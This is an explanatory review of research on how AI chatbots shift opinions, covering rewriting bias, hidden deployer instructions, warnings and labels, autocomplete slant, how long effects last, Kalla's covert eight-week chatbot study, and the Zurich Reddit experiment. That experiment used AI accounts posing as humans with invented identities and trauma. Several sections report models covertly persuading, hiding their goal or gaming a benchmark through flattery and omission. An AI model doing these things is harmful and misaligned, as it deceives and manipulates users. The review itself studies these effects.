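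The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with software trained on posts that people had labelled. The bias is the rewritten post's score minus the original's, so a post that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has a bias of +0.1. Models from all five families they tested changed the posts in consistent directions. For example, Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

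The main analysis includes only rewritten posts that stayed on the original side, since people would probably not publish a post that contradicted their own view. It therefore shows that the models made opinions stronger or weaker, not that the models reversed them. Results were similar when the researchers included all the posts.

A political lean may explain only part of this. Gemma made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which looks more like a habit of writing positively. The opinions models stated when asked directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with the bias in their rewriting, and on atheism the stated opinions and the bias went in opposite directions. A chatbot's stated opinion is therefore not a reliable guide to how it will slant someone else's text.

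Nobody read these posts as part of the study, so Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to explore what might happen if AI edited the posts on a social network. In its simplest form, the editing works like this:

edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

The neutral point is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the original opinion survives. If m is 0.8 and the neutral point is 0.7, a post from someone whose opinion is 0.5 would come out at 0.54.

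People in the model then form new opinions by combining their starting opinion with the edited posts they read. If everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their starting opinion a weight of 20%, the group eventually settles at about 0.59. This shift of 0.09 is more than twice the 0.04 from a single edit, because the AI keeps editing posts by people whose opinions its earlier edits have already moved. The example assumes that AI edits every post and that people keep responding in the same way.

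*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) similarly argues that chatbots' selective facts, built-in assumptions and small differences in emphasis can add up to a significant influence. But Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found some evidence against such a build-up, as two months of deliberate hidden persuasion barely changed people's views.

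### Instructions the user cannot see

A request for balance competes with the deployer's earlier instructions to the model. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people often asked for the pros and cons of a policy, and the secretly slanted models still shifted opinions. A model can satisfy both the user and the deployer by listing arguments on each side but making one side's arguments weaker.

The deployer may not intend the slant. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that gets its chatbot, Grok, to add context to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran Grok with X's instructions for this feature and gave it posts about abortion. Grok's context supported the post's stance more often when the post opposed abortion than when it supported abortion rights. The researchers could trace this to a single guideline in the instructions because X had published them, which most deployers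 do not do.

### Whether a shift is a fault

A fair briefing that changes someone's mind may have done its job. For example, a resident who learns that a street closure cut injuries by a third has a good reason to support closing a street. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding that models persuade mainly through evidence and argument, because people persuade each other in the same way. He was discussing models that researchers had told to persuade, but his argument fits a balanced briefing better, since asking for balance gives a model less reason to stretch the facts.

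Preventing any shift in readers' views could also require distortion. When the evidence favours one side, a model can keep those views unchanged only by leaving out some of the better arguments or overstating the weaker ones. Readers would then know less about the subject than they could have.

The opposing argument is that persuasion in Simon's sense depends on reasons people can inspect, and nobody can inspect an argument the model left out. Someone who asks for a briefing also hasn't agreed to be persuaded, and may check it less carefully than they would a campaign leaflet.

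Some questions also have no correct answer. Whether feminism has gone far enough depends on people's values as well as on facts about pay and violence, so it is hard to say that a 3.7-point shift brought anyone closer to the truth. A lean that the major chatbots share would also push millions of people in the same direction, whereas newspapers with different slants partly offset each other.

Much of this disagreement is about whether readers would keep their new opinion after seeing what the briefing left out. Researchers could test this by giving people a briefing, then showing them the strongest missing arguments and measuring their opinions again. If opinions returned to where they began, the first shift would have depended on the omissions.

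### Deliberation as a standard

Hewitt and colleagues propose judging influence by the process that produces it, which doesn't require people to agree on the right answer first. Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again.

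The argument for this standard is that poll participants hear opposing views, learn about the subject and change their minds for reasons they accept. If talking with a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as the poll did, that is some evidence that the chatbot's influence is legitimate. Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion in the poll with the average change after people talked with a chatbot.

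Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the chatbot conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both the general political questions and the questions about AI. The control group showed no sign of it, so neither retaking the survey nor using a chatbot explains it.

But such a relationship can hide a consistent slant. Suppose three proposals gained 2, 6 and 10 points in a deliberative poll and 7, 11 and 15 points after conversations with a chatbot. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, yet the chatbot raised support for every proposal by 5 points more than the poll did. A general tendency to describe proposals favourably, like the one Gemma may have shown with social media posts, would not weaken the correlation.

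Deliberative polls reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while the chatbots left it almost unchanged. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but they did not confirm this. Participants in a deliberative poll also meet people who disagree with them, which may soften their views in a way that reading about the other side does not.

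The researchers list several weaknesses in the standard. Public opinion and the facts can change after a poll, so they left out immigration and some other issues because the data on them were too old. Half of the topics they used were about how chatbots should behave, and opinions on that may also change quickly. All the participants were American, and other political traditions may not regard this kind of deliberation as the ideal. A chatbot's results could also differ from a poll's because the chatbot gave people better information, and the benchmark would wrongly score this as a failure.

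For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. A model could learn to produce the same changes of opinion by flattering people or leaving things out, and still get the same score.

Deliberative polls also depend on a balanced briefing. Experts choose which facts and arguments to include, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that no one can make that choice from a completely neutral position. Language models learn from much of the same published material that experts use. If both overlook the same facts or arguments, the chatbot's answers will match the poll's results, and their shared error will count as fairness on the benchmark.

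## Warnings, labels and knowing the source

Readers cannot see what a briefing leaves out, but they can be warned that it may be slanted. In some experiments, a warning of a few sentences halved a chatbot's influence, while in others a clear warning made no difference. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the warnings' content.

| What people learned | Effect on persuasion in political experiments |
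|---|---|
| An AI wrote the text | No measurable change |
| AI can be biased | No measurable change |
| AI can have instructions to persuade people | Cut by about half |
| This chatbot has instructions to change your opinion | Cut by about half |
| This AI favours the other political party | Cut by about a quarter |

The experiments behind these figures used different models and topics, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the warnings that worked all revealed a motive or an allegiance, not just that people were dealing with an AI.

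### Authorship labels

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking with an AI. One hope is that such labels will lead people to think more critically about what they read.

In 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

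The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this shift, which was 0.1 points larger with the AI label than with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

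Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so participants had noticed the labels. The AI label was also new information for many readers, since only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had.

There are hints that an AI label slightly weakens a message's effect. Older people responded about 3 points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one. When the researchers left out everyone who disbelieved their label, the overall gap between the labels grew to 1.8 points, which was close to statistically significant. But this removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

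The word "expert" may also have made the AI label more flattering than a real one would be. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a plainer label in July 2026, using the EU's "AI generated" badge. One group of UK adults saw the badge before talking with a persuasive chatbot, and a banner repeated the message throughout the conversation. Opinions shifted by 13.1 points in this group and by 12.6 points in a group that saw no label. The researchers could rule out a labeling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

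This label gave people little new information. In every group, 98 or 99% knew they had talked with a chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

Some earlier studies found a stronger dislike of AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes research in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. But that research measured how people rated the arguments, not whether their opinions changed.

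Labels may matter more for images than for text. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This may be because an AI-generated picture of a flood is no evidence that the flood happened, whereas an argument about taxes can be sound whoever wrote it.

### Arguing back

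People might even be easier to persuade in a conversation when they know the other side is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with a chatbot and others with another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

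People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more.

Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI has no real opinions, or that its position is fixed. Changing another person's mind is satisfying, so people make the effort with a human but see little point with a machine. Arguing also strengthens people's existing view by making them think of reasons for it, and those who just listen don't get this protection.

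The experiments support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer. This fits the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, which found that labels on written messages had no effect. Tomaino's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

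Other studies of conversations have not found the same advantage. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a model argued against conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs about equally well whether the researchers described it as an AI tool or a human expert. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* features researchers discussing their own study, in which people changed their beliefs more if they thought a human expert was speaking, while a ChatGPT label made no difference. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a medical review, describes an experiment with 554 people in which a model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought it was human.

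The results may differ because people had different ideas of whom they were talking to. Tomaino's participants thought they were talking to another participant, who would know no more than they did about when to exercise. People may be quicker to argue with an equal than with an expert. The topics also differed, since a preference for morning exercise is partly a matter of taste, unlike the truth of a conspiracy theory.

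### Disclosing the intent to persuade

People who know they are talking with an AI may still not expect it to have an agenda. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* cites work by Tormala and Lu, who found that people consider AI less biased and less intent on persuasion than a person. A notice that a chatbot has instructions to persuade them may therefore give them new information.

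*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this with a third group. All 1,500 participants talked with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policy positions. The third group saw the AI label, and their card also said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position it would promote. The card quoted the chatbot's instructions and showed that they included an order to hide its goal. People had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the warning during the conversation.

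| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and disclosure of intent | 6.3 |

After adjusting for starting attitudes, the researchers estimated that disclosing the intent reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3). They estimated a reduction on all 60 issues. The chatbot was not told which group a participant was in, so it could not have softened its arguments for those who had seen its instructions.

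About half of the shift remained. The experiment had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation, so part of the 6.3 points could come from answering the questions twice. But the chatbot's position did not depend on the participant's first answer, so regression to the mean would not have favoured its side. Most of the 6.3 points are therefore probably real influence on people who had read the chatbot's instructions minutes earlier.

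People who saw the disclosure reported looking for flaws and arguing back more than people who did not see it. They also found the conversation more manipulative, but they were no angrier. They did not cut the conversation short, and they wrote slightly more messages. Outside an experiment, some people would presumably close the chat as soon as they saw the disclosure, which the experiment could not measure.

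The disclosure also damaged the reputation of the political campaign supposedly behind the conversation. People found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A real campaign would therefore have good reason to hide or soften such a disclosure, and the researchers argue that disclosures should be compulsory and open to audit.

They also list some limits. The card revealed the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal together, so they cannot tell which mattered. In earlier research, chatbots had been unusually persuasive on the 60 policies used. People may also start to ignore the notice after seeing it many times.

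In the e-book experiments, however, a "Sponsored" label and a warning hardly reduced the shopping chatbot's influence, perhaps because people had little to lose by taking the book it suggested.

### A general warning about persuasion

A disclosure of intent depends on the deployer telling the truth, but anyone can teach people that chatbots may have hidden goals. Orchinik and Rand wrote a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

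In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the model's effect by 1.8 points on a scale that included choosing which of two charities should receive $100. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the model's effect by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. In a group that was also told which side the model would take, the reduction was 3.5 points. The extra detail made no significant difference, but each of these estimates has a margin of error of more than 3 points.

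Orchinik and Rand combined the two experiments and report that warnings cut belief change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They used this calculation:

percentage reduction = 100 × (change without warning − change with warning) ÷ change without warning

If unwarned people move by 8 points and warned people by 4, the reduction is 50%. The researchers calculated this percentage separately for 32 comparisons, one for each combination of warning and topic or style of argument, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

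They also averaged the reductions in points, which gave 2.06. Unwarned participants moved by 8.42 points on average, and 2.06 is only 24% of that. The two averages probably give different weight to the two experiments, which makes dividing one by the other misleading. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Invented data, in points | Housing | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Change without warning | 4 | 12 |
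| Change with warning | 2 | 6 |
| Reduction | 2 | 6 |

The warning halves the change in both columns. Suppose the housing experiment is larger and more precise, so it gets 90% of the weight in the average reduction. The average reduction is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points. If the average change without a warning weights both columns equally, it is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30%, even though the warning cut the change by 50% in both columns.

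The 48% figure may be too low. Some of the change in the unwarned group was regression to the mean, which a warning cannot prevent, so the warnings may have removed more than half of the models' influence. For example, if regression accounted for 2 of 8 points and a warning cut the total to 4, persuasion would have fallen from 6 points to 2, or by two thirds.

General trust in AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could be due to chance. A warning that made people distrust every AI answer would be much less useful.

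### Warnings of political bias

A warning can also reduce the influence of correct information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed not to invent evidence, then argued for the view that most academic economists hold.

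Before the conversation, one group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Two other groups read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. The stronger version of this warning also described the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Its facts were true but selective. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

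The table shows how far agreement with the misconception fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Warning | Fall in agreement | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI may be biased | 1.17 | 2% (not significant) |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest warning left 72% of the correction intact, but among people who had strongly believed a misconception, the share who gave it up completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warnings also lowered trust in chatbots and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

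The conversations suggest why, since people who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more but were not clearly more dismissive. This resembles the response to the disclosure of intent and is the opposite of what Tomaino saw in people who thought an AI was not worth arguing with. People can argue against a sound argument as easily as a misleading one, so resistance alone does not make them better informed.

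Politicians already make such accusations. Trump has often called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have pointed to racial and gender bias in it. If claims like these weaken accurate corrections, a party could protect a popular misconception by attacking the chatbots that contradict it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning had almost no effect in their experiment, whereas Orchinik and Rand's worked well. The wording may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison described bias as a flaw that remains despite developers' efforts, and called AI systems "helpful tools". Orchinik and Rand told people that someone might be using the model to manipulate them. The topics may matter too, because a truthful argument about a factual mistake is harder to resist than a one-sided argument about the death penalty. Nobody has compared the two wordings in the same experiment.

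Warnings about mistakes can work when the task is to spot mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people followed fewer of an AI's incorrect medical recommendations when the study described the AI's reliability as a risk of error rather than as a rate of accuracy. A good warning should also leave people willing to follow correct advice. The experiments on political persuasion did not test this, because none compared a warning's effect on true and false arguments.

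### Writing assistants

Warnings failed in a study of AI writing assistants published in Science Advances in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments. Participants wrote a short essay while a model that the researchers had told to favour one side suggested how to continue their sentences. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and participants could accept it by pressing Tab.

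In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw the slanted suggestions ended up closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone, by almost half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The suggestions had more effect than giving another group a list of the same arguments to read before writing. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions moved towards the model's side.

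The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four topics. The suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for felons, according to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

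Most people had not noticed a problem, and about three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. But failing to notice the bias does not fully explain its influence, since the warning did not help, and people who noticed a slant in Fisher and colleagues' chatbots were still influenced.

The content of the warning may be part of the reason. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they told people to be careful because the AI would be biased. Science News compares the warning to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The central message of the disclosures that worked was that someone had told the model to change people's views, and neither description of this warning includes that.

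The task was also very different from a conversation. When a chatbot makes a claim, a forewarned person can object in reply. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the person's own sentence, while they are deciding what to write. They have no opponent to argue with, so a warning that works by making people argue back has little chance to work.

Writing can also change opinions by itself. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, told Dolan that people may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. The slanted arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments could not separate these explanations. A person who rejects a suggestion's wording may still write about the subject it raised, which could explain why the opinions of people who never pressed the tab key also shifted.

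The second experiment might also have missed a modest benefit, because it divided 1,097 people between several groups. A warning that cut the shift by a quarter, as the partisan warnings did, would be much harder to detect than one that cut it by half.

Williams-Ceci suggests testing warnings that appear alongside each biased suggestion. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his.

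## How long the effects last and how large they are in ordinary use

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of a conversation the researchers had arranged. Outside a study, a persuader has to find people willing to talk, and any change of opinion has to last until they vote or spend their money. Evidence on both points was scarce until 2026.

### Months after the conversation

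Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained one month after people had talked with it about British politics. David Rand gives a higher figure for Britain, about half, and says a third of the effect remained in the American election experiment (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). The chatbot had moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, so a third would be about 1.3 points, with the election still about a month away.

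*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* found that the effect faded more slowly. Claude 3.5's arguments for lower college fees moved attitudes by 0.363 points on the study's scale, and 57% of that shift (0.206 points) remained after five weeks. A video of a human advocate had about the same effect as the chatbot at both measurements, so persuasion can last for weeks even when it involves neither AI nor a conversation.

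Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. In September 2026 they contacted everyone who had taken part in their experiments on British policy, in which the human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to champion debaters and professional canvassers. Of 4,055 participants, 2,782 (about 69%) rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The table shows the effects in percentage points relative to a control group.

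| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| Models' lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The models kept about 14% of their effect and the humans about 5%, but this doesn't show that human influence fades faster. If the humans had also kept 14%, their later effect would have been 1.0 point, well within the interval.

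The effects seem to fade more slowly as time passes. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than was measured. Much of the change probably disappears within weeks, and a small part lasts much longer. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants.

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give Save the Children part of a £1 bonus. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the participants made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

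But the charity kept the original donations. A persuader who needs only one decision loses little if the effect fades afterwards, and a campaign can time its conversations for the last days before a vote. Rand says roughly one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the US, changed which candidate they would vote for if the election were held that day. He points out that this measures voting intentions, not actual votes.

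### Who answers the second survey

Estimates of how long persuasion lasts depend on who answers the follow-up survey. Suppose a model shifts the opinions of 50 people by 20 points and doesn't shift those of another 50, an average of 10 points, and nobody's opinion changes afterwards. If 40 of the persuaded people and 20 of the others answer the follow-up survey, the average among them is 13.3 points, and the effect seems to have grown. If 20 of the persuaded people and 40 of the others answer, the average is 6.7 points, and a third of the effect seems to have faded.

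Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues avoided this mistake by calculating the immediate effect from the same conversations they followed up. In the example, the immediate and later averages would then both be 13.3 or both be 6.7, which correctly shows no fading.

This doesn't help if people whose new opinions lasted are more likely to return. For example, someone who kept thinking about a policy may be more likely both to keep the new opinion and to answer another survey about it. The 1.9 points would then be too high for the participants as a whole.

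Selective return would bias the comparison between models and humans only if it worked differently in the two groups. Their return rates did not differ. The researchers also gave extra weight to people who resembled those who had dropped out, and tested how much the result changed under different assumptions about the missing people. The models were still more persuasive than the humans in both checks. The models' effect compared with the control group is less certain, because the lower bound of its interval is already only 0.4 points.

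### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A field experiment measures effects in people's everyday lives instead of during a survey. In the preregistered field experiment by Kalla, 3,160 people were part of a study that lasted eight weeks. A computer assigned each of them to one of three groups:

- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot with a hidden aim. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view that the user had held at the start.
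- The overt group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.
- The control group used only the unmodified chatbot.

| Group | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| Overt | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Eight weeks of covert persuasion therefore had about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the covert persuasion would have shifted them by a little under 1 point and the open conversation by 9 points. The 9-point shift is close to the average in the large British experiments.

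The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how well people's starting attitudes predict their final ones. The true effect could be about three times the estimate, but it would still be far below 0.36.

### Few exposures or weak ones

A small average can arise because few people heard the arguments or because the arguments barely moved those who did. In its simplest form:

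average effect = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed

Two invented cases give the same average as the experiment:

| Invented data | Share exposed | Effect on those exposed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare topic, strong arguments | 10% | 0.34 | 0.034 |
| Common topic, weak arguments | 100% | 0.034 | 0.034 |

If the topic rarely came up, a covert chatbot could still strongly influence the people who asked about it, and it would have more influence on subjects that people ask about often. But if the topic came up for everyone, covert arguments are weak.

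Researchers could separate the two by comparing covert-group users who raised the topic with control-group users who also raised it. Comparing them with covert-group users who didn't raise it would be misleading, because people who ask a chatbot about economic policy probably care more about it than people who don't.

Other experiments suggest that low exposure is at least part of the explanation. In the experiment where everyone had to read a history summary, GPT-4o's default slant moved opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect. But those summaries covered obscure events, which probably made readers easier to influence.

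Timing may also have favoured the overt conversation. It came at the end, while some of the covert arguments came weeks earlier, so their effects had time to fade.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations. This argument is stronger because participants in the overt group changed their opinions considerably, so neither stubborn participants nor an insensitive questionnaire can explain the small covert effect.

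A survey experiment measures how a conversation affects the people who have it, not how many people will have one. Its result overstates the danger only if readers take it as a forecast for the whole population. For a chatbot that discusses its topic only when it comes up, Kalla's estimate is a much better forecast.

The experiment is a less reliable guide to other kinds of influence. It covered a single economic policy, whereas a company could slant a chatbot's answers on many subjects, or on the candidates in the week before an election. A chatbot could also bring up the topic itself. Campaigns can contact voters, and fake accounts can join online discussions, without anyone asking first.

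### What people ask and what they are told

According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on the survey's wording. More people see political answers without asking a chatbot, since 65% of Americans say they see AI summaries in search engines at least sometimes.

The same article reports an audit by Princeton researchers in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. They had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Memory lets ChatGPT use what it has learned about a person from earlier conversations. Two AI judges scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

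With memory on, the slant of the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a tiny shift of roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. This figure does not measure a change in anyone's opinion. ChatGPT openly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

A model that leans towards the user's side would tend to strengthen existing views instead of changing them. It would also push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so it might widen political divisions without helping either party.

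### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view has changed can award the successful commenter a "delta". Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe how the system worked:

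1. Other language models estimated the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier posts. The persuading models used these estimates in one of the experiment's three conditions.
2. A model wrote 16 possible replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 produced the personalised and generic replies. For the third condition, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
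3. A model acting as a judge compared the replies and picked a winner.
4. An account that posed as an ordinary user posted the winning reply after a random delay.

The researchers told the forum's moderators only after they had finished, and the moderators informed users in April 2025. People objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling without consent. Some accounts had claimed professional expertise or described personal trauma. The researchers had also told at least some of the models to disregard the ethical implications of their replies. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the principal investigator received a formal warning, and the draft paper is no longer publicly available.

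Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a job, a nationality or a history of trauma, and 46% referred to the identity of the poster or another group. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have, and 75% cited outside sources. The models' comments were more adversarial than human counter-arguments on the forum, appealed more to authority, and relied more on outside sources than on experience.

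This is good evidence of how the system behaved when its makers wanted it to win arguments and put few ethical limits on it. But the judge model had rejected 15 of every 16 replies, so the comments partly reflect what that model rated as persuasive. The released data also omit which model or condition produced each comment, so nobody can use them to test whether the personalised replies differed from the generic ones.

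Jaidka and Ahmed examined only the text, so their analysis cannot show that the tactics worked. Measuring persuasion would require comparing the replies' success with that of other replies to similar posts. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, but a delta may mark a small change of view, and the people who award them have asked to be challenged. Whether a comment contains a cue that could exploit a mental shortcut is also partly a matter of judgement. They applied this label to a comment praising construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts, which many people would call an ordinary anecdote.

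### Texting voters

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI to reach people who had not asked for a debate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a system that texts voters and uses a model to answer anyone who replies, drawing on speeches, press releases and other material the campaign has approved. Campaigns can read the conversations, and one company scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate. Most states do not require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI.

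Most people ignore the messages. Vector Political, a firm that works for Democrats, sent more than 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts. Ace Parsi, a candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or about 1.7 for every 100.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, gives a higher response rate of 5 to 10% in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The difference may be partly because replies such as "STOP" don't lead to a conversation. He told CBS News that 10 to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. If that applies to Vector's 35,000 conversations, 3,500 to 7,000 of them lasted that long, although an hour of texting can include long pauses.

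A simple calculation shows how much low engagement dilutes persuasion. Suppose that each of the 35,000 conversations moved a voter by 10 points, about as much as in the survey experiments:

35,000 × 10 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.12 points per text

If each voter received three texts, the average would be 0.35 points per voter, and even that is probably too high. Vector trains its model in deep canvassing, which persuaded people less in the British experiments than simply telling a model to be persuasive. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells a similar service, says Convos's model discusses only material the campaign has provided, which limits the number of claims it can make. Also, people who answer a campaign's text may already support the candidate.

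The conversations can be useful to a campaign even if they don't change anyone's mind. Parsi's team used them to learn what voters cared about, and he personally called people the system had marked as strongly opposed to him.

Low engagement also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which remains high.

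### The sceptics' case

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a technology that persuades better than experts, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects outside studies. One explanation, from Simon, is that persuading people who are listening is easier than getting their attention, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

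The midterms fit this account. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns and their supporters spent more than $187 million on nearly 300 AI-generated ads, mostly for Republicans, and that the Democrats won by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted. Three networks of accounts linked to China got most of their attention on X from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, who also worked on the Reddit analysis, told CNA that most small operations probably fail to reach people at all.

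But an election result is weak evidence about persuasion. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and there is no way to check. The ads were also pictures and videos, often absurd ones, so their failure tells us little about conversations. A shift of 1 or 2 points would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else in a campaign, and if opposing campaigns both use AI, the effects could cancel out. Some covert operations may also have gone unnoticed. The absence of visible effects is therefore better evidence against a dramatic influence than against a small one.

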